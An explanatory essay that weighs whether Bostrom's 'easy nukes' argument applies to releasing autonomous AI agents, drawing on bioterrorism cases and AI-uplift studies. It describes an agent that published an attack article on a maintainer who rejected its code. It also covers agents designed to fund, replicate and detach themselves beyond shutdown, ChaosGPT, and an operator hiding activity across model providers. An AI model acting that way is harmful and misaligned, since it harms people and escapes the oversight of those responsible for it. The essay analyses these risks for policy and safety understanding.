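# Does the "easy nukes" argument apply to releasing autonomous AI agents?

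## The easy-nukes argument and what it means to release an AI agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the "easy nukes" thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It describes a world in which almost anyone could build a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom used it to argue that civilization may owe its survival partly to the difficulty of destroying it. Among billions of people, a few will want to cause a catastrophe, and often the main thing stopping them is that they lack the means. The paper takes most of its examples from nuclear physics, biotechnology and climate change.

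AI agents are a newer candidate for the same reasoning. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person can start one and then give up control of it, on purpose or through neglect. If doing so is cheap, simple and very harmful, agents may belong in the same class as Bostrom's imaginary bombs.

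### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom's story begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard, and while out walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb built on that principle turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce.

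Nobody could have known in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to build. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy was never the obstacle. A kilotonne of explosive yield is about 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Suppose instead that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion.

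In this alternative history, Szilard tries secrecy first. Few colleagues will stop publishing if he asks without giving a reason, but explaining himself would spread the dangerous idea further. As physics advances, any inventive science student could also discover the method. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 300 physicists each had an independent one percent chance of talking, the chance that all of them would keep the secret would be only about one in twenty.

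Szilard and Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to outlaw nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, though the government cannot tell the public why. Universities close their physics departments. The dismissed researchers wonder what the secret is, and some work it out. One tells a friend in order to show off, another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong, and scientists abroad discover the effect independently.

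The remaining option is to confiscate the materials. No civilization can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize every windowpane, but shards would litter the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and people who want to see what happens would destroy one city after another. In the ending Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until society is too broken to assemble another bomb, although somebody still remembers how it works.

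### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

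This condition is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
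- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Ordinary deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual because its members are willing to be caught and punished. That is why Bostrom's remedies include far stronger policing and global governance.

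"Devastation" here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15 percent is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, as a share of population. World output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because the practical question is how bad things must get to justify drastic changes in government.

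Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable on present evidence to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any attainable set of capabilities would make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He allows for a continuum of positions between the two. He also points out that whether a "recipe for ruin" exists (his phrase for something simple, easy to carry out and immensely destructive) depends on contingent facts about the world as well as on the laws of nature. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. By the same logic, the harm a rogue program can do depends on the state of the computers it reaches.

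### How easy, and how destructive

Bostrom uses the easy-nukes world to illustrate what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual alone makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. A technology that causes more destruction per incident can be harder to use and still pose this danger.

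Three variants show how this works. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which plainly qualifies. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom doubts that this reaches the threshold. Most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, would become a much greater threat. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people also need a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release.

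The bomb and the pathogen take the same labour to make, but they differ in how many teams must succeed to devastate civilization. A bomb of a few kilotons ruins part of one city, so bombers would need thousands of separate year-long projects. Informers, police or incompetence could stop any of them, and governments would be on alert after the first explosion. With the pathogen, one success would be enough. Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years in a world where a team could make such a pathogen. His view has some historical support, since Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

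The attackers also don't need a common plan. In the easy-nukes world, it might take hundreds of bombers to destroy civilization, but each could act alone, without knowing that the others exist.

Bostrom's other categories cover dangers that do not depend on malice. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, as when two nuclear powers would each gain by striking first.

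In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many ordinary actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world where the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. No single driver or factory owner in that world could wreck civilization or would want to.

A Type-0 vulnerability exists when responsible people adopt a technology in good faith and a hidden risk in it accidentally causes devastation. Bostrom illustrates the kind of error involved with the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons but got 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium.

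### The argument as a product

Bostrom gives the Type-1 argument in words, but it has a simple arithmetical form. Devastation becomes likely when

N × f × s × h ≥ T

where N is the number of people able to attempt the act, f is the fraction of them who are willing, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, h is the harm from each success and T is the threshold of devastation.

For easy nukes, N is close to the whole human population, which the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put at 8.2 billion for July 2026. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If f is exactly one in a million, there are 8,200 bombers. If every attempt succeeds and every bomb kills a million people, the product is 8.2 billion deaths, which is above the threshold of 1.23 billion, or 15 percent of the population.

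Taken literally, the result is absurd, since the death toll equals the world's population. Many bombs would hit the same cities, far fewer than 8,200 cities have a million people, and survivors would scatter into the countryside. The estimate is still useful because it exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. At a million deaths per bomb, 1,230 successes are enough, so the conclusion holds even if 85 percent of attempts fail, or if only one person in 6.7 million is willing. The economic half of Bostrom's definition would probably be met sooner, once several hundred large cities were destroyed. This margin also explains why Bostrom expects little from efforts to shrink the residual.

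The same arithmetic separates the two "moderately easy" cases. Those 8,200 people could form at most 1,640 teams of five, and only if each person found four others. Assume a few-kiloton device kills 50,000 people. If every team succeeded, 82 million people would die each year, which is only one percent of humanity. The teams would have to continue at that rate for fifteen years, without being stopped, to reach the threshold.

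Where one success is enough, as in bio-doom, the risk is the chance that at least one attempt works. If n independent attempts each have probability s of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With 1,640 teams and a success rate of only one in 500, it is about 96 percent.

An earlier model has much the same structure. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) multiplied E, the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilization, by P, the chance per year that any one of them triggers it. The civilization's median survival time in years is roughly 0.7 divided by E × P. As a stand-in for E, Sotos used the number of scientists who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques over eight years, about 180,000. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, the median would be 39 years.

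Two features of this model are useful for thinking about AI agents. First, it measures risk per year, so a small annual risk accumulates. Second, P covers every reason someone might trigger the technology, including folly and ineptitude, whereas Bostrom's apocalyptic residual includes only people who would do it knowingly. Sotos also assumes that the technology never fails once somebody triggers it. That is a strong assumption for a pathogen, and a stronger one for software that has to keep running to do harm.

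### Agents, weights and harnesses

An AI agent is built around a model, today usually a large language model. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted to produce useful output from text or images. To do anything in the world, the model needs compute (processing hardware and running time) and a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out the action and reports the result. This cycle repeats for as long as someone pays for the compute.

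Harnesses can be downloaded like other software. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports more than 300,000 downloads of Prime Agent, a harness for programming, between its launch in August 2026 and early October. Running with the model GLM-5.3, Prime Agent coordinated more than 2,000 agents over two weeks to rewrite its own code in another programming language.

An incident involving Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library Matplotlib, shows more clearly what a lightly supervised agent looks like. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to the library, Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking him. According to Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, its anonymous operator later explained the set-up. The agent ran in a harness called OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine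 with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Scheduled reminders prompted the agent to look for work, and a plain-English file described its personality and included permission to edit the file. The operator mostly just sent replies of five to ten words.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent, MJ Rathbun, wrote the article without direction. But it had an operator, who had set it up, was reading its messages, and let it run for six days after the article appeared. Its account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

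Who can stop an agent depends partly on where its model runs. Many developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. The developer can't cut off someone who is running their own copy. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

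### Publishing, launching and abandoning

"Releasing an AI" can refer to any of three acts, and each affects a different part of the product.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can recall the copies. But it does not by itself launch an agent, since somebody must still supply compute and a harness. Publication raises N because it lets more people run an agent that no provider can switch off.

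Launching an agent that is meant to have no owner is the closest equivalent of setting off one of Bostrom's bombs. Whether an agent has an owner depends on who has authority over it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes an agent as autonomous when no person or organization retains authority over its behaviour. By that definition, a self-driving car is not autonomous, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent is autonomous if its maker has given up all authority over it, even if the maker wrote its goals. An agent built by another agent that keeps no authority over it is also autonomous.

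*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding definition. A "self-sovereign agent" works without real-time human oversight, obtains the resources to pay for its own operation, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when its circumstances change. Qu and colleagues treat these as steps on a scale. Ordinary agents are at the bottom, because they depend on a human sponsor for accounts and compute and stop when the sponsor ends the process. The top is "launch-and-detach", where the agent continues regardless of what its developer intends. Moving up the scale involves self-replication, in which an agent makes a working copy of itself, including its model, on another machine.

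Some people are already trying to build such agents. COAI Research, in *Position: When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, examines Automaton, an open-source project whose makers advertise an agent that earns the money to keep itself running, improves itself and replicates without needing a human. COAI Research calls the claim provocative, and an advertisement is poor evidence of what a program can do. In January 2026, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* took the opposite view, that no true "free agents" existed because all AI systems remained under human control. Its definition is stricter, however, because it requires a free agent to have its own goals and interests. A program that mechanically pursues a goal set by a maker who is no longer involved wouldn't meet that definition, but it could still do damage.

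A person can abandon a running agent without planning to. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that pay their own running costs on blockchain networks, which no single party can switch off, and that keep running after their owners die, lose the access keys or lose interest. They call such agents "feralized", after domestic animals gone wild. Their paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and it documents no case of an agent outliving its owner. But it does identify a real weakness in oversight, correction and legal liability, which all depend on an owner who can be found.

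A more mundane form of abandonment is already common. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a study by the firm Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 percent had not run for 180. All of these dormant agents kept their access to company systems, and outsiders could still have started about a quarter of them. The head of Arrakis said that in most companies nobody owns an agent once people stop using it. Arrakis sells security, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and some of the agents run only every three months, so they may not be abandoned. A dormant program on a company's server is also very different from an agent that supports itself. The figures are still good evidence that owners lose track of agents unintentionally.

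For the comparison with easy nukes, "agent release" means setting an agent running with the intention or the effect that nobody controls it afterwards. This includes deliberate launches, as well as abandonment when the agent keeps running. It excludes publishing weights, though that makes both easier. Abandonment fits awkwardly into the Type-1 argument because f counts people willing to cause ruin, which a forgetful owner is not. Sotos's P can include the forgetful owner because it covers ineptitude.

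### Five premises

For the easy-nukes argument to apply to agent release, five things would have to be true.

Releasing an agent would have to be cheap, including the cost of starting it and of the hardware or rented compute that keeps it running. It would also have to take little skill, since every requirement beyond downloading a program and typing an instruction reduces N. These two premises correspond to the glass, metal and battery in Bostrom's example.

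For the argument to apply, release would also have to be irreversible. Bostrom didn't need to state this condition for bombs, because an explosion is over before anyone can intervene. An agent does its harm over hours or months, so h shrinks if somebody can find it and shut it down in that time.

AI agent releases would be devastating only if each did great harm, or if there were so many that moderate harms added up. At 8,200 successful releases, the number in the easy-nukes calculation, each would have to cause about 150,000 deaths or its share of a decade-long economic collapse.

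Finally, enough people would have to be willing to launch an agent. Bostrom's bomber must want to destroy a city, or at least not mind destroying one, but someone who launches an agent may only want to make money or see what it does, and may expect no harm. That could make f far larger than one in a million, though an agent launched to earn money may also do far less damage than one launched to destroy.

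## How the argument moved from biological weapons to AI agents

Warnings that technology would let individuals cause mass destruction predate Bostrom's paper. For most of their history, the main example was an engineered pathogen. AI entered the discussion first as a possible aid to someone making a pathogen, and only later as something a person might release.

### Joy, Rees and Bostrom

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons had required raw materials that were almost impossible to get, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually been large undertakings. Joy thought people would be able to use the newer technologies with knowledge alone, without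 rare materials or big facilities, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also noted that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had kept much of the older weapons work in their own laboratories.

Joy worried most about self-replication, because a bomb explodes only once, while an organism or robot that copies itself can become many. In the product N × f × s × h, replication raises h, the harm from each success, without further effort by the attacker. Joy also thought that attackers would not have to be suicidal, because they could design a nanotechnological weapon to spare a particular region or group. That would raise f, the fraction of people willing to attack.

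Joy had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, and he did not count ordinary software among the great dangers. He wrote that self-copying programs could be a nuisance and at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. He expected much greater damage from replication in the physical world. The intelligent machines in his argument were robots, which he thought might be possible by 2030. His forecasts have a mixed record, and nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines he considered quite likely within 20 years.

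The essay also briefly explains why such attacks had been rare. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years. He had the motive to do worse but not the training, and Joy remarked that it was lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

The British astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* when his book *Our Final Century?* came out in 2003. He wrote that there would still be embittered loners and dissident groups by the middle of the century, whatever else changed, and that in an interconnected world a single loner might be one too many. Rees mentioned both "bio" and "cyber" threats, giving computer attacks a larger place than Joy had. Turney's (2003) review for *The Independent*, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, ran under a headline about a bored teenager who could destroy the planet.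 Rees told The Sunday Times that technologies which give individuals a global reach would set security against liberty, a conflict that Bostrom's proposals for surveillance later raised too.

Bostrom gave the argument a definition and a threshold, and kept biology as the leading real-world example. He suggests that advances in do-it-yourself biohacking, or biology practised by amateurs outside institutions, might let anyone with basic training kill millions. As partial defences, he says governments could license amateurs and check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Each of these measures depends on controlling a place, a person or equipment.

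### Why biology was the model case

Biology fits the easy-nukes pattern better than nuclear physics, partly because so many people learn it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. They add that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer new biological systems. Most of this knowledge has medical or agricultural uses, so governments can't classify it as they did bomb design.

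The materials have become cheaper too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans. In 2017 scientists built the virus from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the Manhattan Project. But that price covers only the DNA, and the scientists were experts, so an amateur's costs would be harder to estimate.

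A contagious pathogen multiplies in its victims after release, so an attacker does not have to make enough of it to infect millions of people. According to Transformer, smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 without anyone having manufactured the virus. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario depends on this property.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

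Actual biological attacks have been very rare and far less deadly than this reasoning might suggest. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history.

Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a state. Japanese investigators concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons, which had killed people. Much of the detail about its biological work comes from a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, which interviewed former leaders of the cult. The team reported its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarizes them in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

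By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, including chemical ones. The head of its biological weapons work had studied veterinary medicine and then pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

In 1990 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Danzig's team estimated that members made about 450 tonnes of liquid. The cult sprayed large volumes of it near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and apparently nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult made another 10 to 20 tonnes of liquid, this time to spread anthrax, and released some of it from the roof of a building in a residential district.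 Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

Bleek thinks the most likely reason Aum failed is that it never obtained bacteria capable of causing the harm it wanted. Even with such bacteria, in his view, it would probably have failed at one of several later steps. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to make groups like his waste their time. Rosenau had already pointed out in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that Aum failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. But the cult was also careless, and Bleek warns that a more competent group might do better.

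Whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001 had much more skill. The letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, so some doubt remains about his guilt.

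If the Justice Department was right, one trained insider did what a rich organization with thousands of members could not. A specialist already has the training, the equipment and a legitimate reason to handle dangerous organisms, so background checks on laboratory staff address a real problem. But very few people with the skill have wanted to use it this way. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer, and the anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in its modern history.

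These failures are useful evidence of how hard the work was, but not of how much harm a contagious weapon would do. Botulinum toxin is a poison, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so both lack the contagiousness that made biology the model case.

### Tacit knowledge

Aum struggled partly because its work required tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into written instructions. CNAS, the think tank that published the Danzig report, quotes Danzig in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) as saying that a properly trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

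The easy-nukes argument assumes that information is enough to build a weapon. If a weapon also takes years of practice to build, its instructions can spread around the world while N, the number of people able to make an attempt, stays small.

Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, think that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the ability to ride a bicycle. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that some dangerous work needs only the basic skills.

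Their argument is persuasive about basic skills but weaker about whole projects, since a person who can sometimes do each step may still fail when many steps have to work in sequence. An experiment with novices has produced some evidence on both points.

### Evidence on AI help

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made an argument similar to Bostrom's about AI assistance. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he warned that a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious people of average ability. If enough such people gain an easy way to kill millions, he wrote, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Researchers can partly test whether AI provides this help.

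The largest published laboratory trial found that AI assistance had little effect on novices' performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus.

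Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also progressed further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

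These results support one of Jia and colleagues' points, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. They also show that completing a whole sequence is much harder than completing one part of it. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

A later analysis casts doubt on the idea that participants failed because they lacked manual skill. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organization RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. One step involved no lab work, only choosing materials from a list. In the original analysis, 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had finished the task, which suggested a success rate of 21 percent for the manual work. The notebooks showed that many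 of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 41 percent.

This was partly because the AI models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they reasonably conclude that a new trial might find a larger effect. The 41 percent figure may still overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory.

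AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47 with scientific training and programming experience mostly did one task each under one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

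The groups were small, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. Still, a fourfold difference is large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws the same conclusion from the two studies, that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with university biology training may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, AI may help someone like the suspected sender of the anthrax letters more than Rees's embittered loner.

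Developers run their own tests before releasing a model, usually without a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company says that the result was not statistically significant and that it did not check whether the plans would work. If every developer measures only what a new model adds to the previous ones, they can also miss a large rise in total risk that happens in small steps.

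### What AI help would do to the yearly risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) tried to turn results of this kind into a probability. Righetti considered only epidemics that a lone attacker or very small group starts with an engineered virus. For each of several groups of people, the model multiplies the number of people by the share able to make a virus, the share who avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. This is a more detailed version of N × f × s × h.

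Righetti estimates that, without AI help, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus as complex as influenza, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year. In the AI scenario, Righetti assumes that an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering gain this ability, and that AI also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people then rises to about 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1 percent. If these rates stayed constant, the median wait for an epidemic would fall from about 460 years to about 70.

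Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1 percent without AI help and 0.6 percent with it. The estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's own range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign that models from mid-2025 had reached the 10-point threshold, but it can't quite rule that out, because at the top of its margin of error, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent.

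Righetti is less pessimistic than Bostrom about two of the quantities. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may exceed one person in a million, while Righetti assumes that, without AI help, between 0.01 and 0.3 people per million would try to make a virus in a given year, depending on their training. Righetti's central estimate for the death toll of an epidemic is 2.5 million, with an upper figure of 10 million. Even the upper figure is less than one percent of the 1.23 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation. A Type-1 vulnerability in biology would require a much deadlier pathogen or many more attacks.

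### From assistant to hazard

In all of these studies, AI affects who can make a weapon. The weapon is still a pathogen, and a person still has to obtain materials, work with them and release the result. Defenders can intervene at each step.

The human contribution may be shrinking. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. The agents do much of the work that a human adviser could only explain, although people still built the laboratory, stocked it and dealt with breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous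 with the system.

The argument changes more fundamentally when the attacker releases the agent itself. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside considered this case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Their chapter on malicious use opens with Aum's subway attack, discusses bioterrorism, and then turns to people who might deliberately create rogue AIs, which pursue dangerous goals outside human control. They treat this separately from developers losing control of an AI by accident. Their example of a deliberate attempt is ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to destroy humanity and that failed to do so. They argue that releasing a more capable agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to harm people.

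If that is true, the argument no longer depends on a weapon in the ordinary sense, or on an attacker who wants to hurt people. But the claim is still a prediction, and a failed agent from 2023 is weak evidence for it.

Several of the barriers in biology have no close equivalent in software. Starting a program takes no manual skill, so somatic knowledge hardly matters. Expert judgement may still matter when the program fails in an unfamiliar way, although the AI may be able to supply some of it. Repeated attempts are also easier with software. Aum kept trying after each failure, but it managed only a few attempts in several years. With a one percent chance of success per attempt, a person who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But one person's attempts are rarely independent, since the same misunderstanding can ruin all of them.

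Multiplying is harder for an agent than for a virus, which puts the attacker at a disadvantage. A virus copies itself with materials from its victims' bodies, but an agent needs computers powerful enough to run its model, and their owners may notice and shut them off. Joy's view of software as a nuisance may still hold for an agent that can only disrupt computers. It would be wrong for one that could use money, persuasion or stolen access to cause harm elsewhere, including by helping somebody make a pathogen.

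Researchers can at least study agents more directly than biological weapons. Hong and colleagues had to use a stand-in for the dangerous task, whereas experimenters can have an agent copy itself on isolated machines and count how often it succeeds. Batalis also contrasts the very few bioattacks with the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks, from which defenders can learn much more about what stops an attacker.

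The table sets out the five premises for each case. For agents, each premise is still a question.

| Premise | Easy nukes | Pathogens | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release is cheap | Glass, metal and a battery are enough | DNA for horsepox cost about $100,000; Aum spent millions and failed | What do the model, hardware and running time cost, and who pays after the owner leaves? |
| Release takes little skill | An inventive science student could work out the method | About 5 to 7 percent of novices finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Can a novice launch an agent that keeps running without help? |
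| Release is irreversible | The explosion is over before anyone can respond | Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen, though medicine and quarantine can limit its spread | Can defenders find and remove every copy? |
| The harm is devastating | One bomb destroys a city, and hundreds could end civilization | Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths from an epidemic that a lone attacker starts; Bostrom imagines billions | How much harm could one agent do, and would many releases add up? |
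| Enough people are willing | Perhaps more than one person in a million | Righetti assumes 0.01 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year without AI help | Who would launch an agent, and would they have to intend harm? |

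## Three positions on whether the comparison holds

Writers disagree about what sort of danger released AI agents pose. Some expect that one person will soon be able to launch a program that nobody can stop. Others, including several computer security specialists, think a released agent would be another piece of malicious software, which defenders would find and delete. A third worry is that damage could come, mostly without malice, from the agents that millions of people and companies run because they find them useful.

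For short, these are the Type-1 view, the malware view and the ordinary-release view. The labels are loose, and some writers have given arguments for more than one view.

### Who has applied "easy nukes" to AI

*Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly applies the thought experiment to open-source language models. It notes how quickly free alternatives to ChatGPT appeared, including some that people could download and use offline. Somebody then set up ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. The post counts that person among the curious people in Bostrom's story who set off a bomb to see what happens.

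The author worries most about the long term. Even if researchers learn to build a very powerful AI that reliably does what its user wants, somebody could make a version without safety constraints, and a user who wanted destruction would get it. A commenter added that if everyone had a button that could destroy all life, it would be unrealistic to expect more than a few hours to pass before somebody pressed it. The post is about models that people can download and doesn't cover what happens after somebody launches an agent, including how long the agent would last and who could switch it off.

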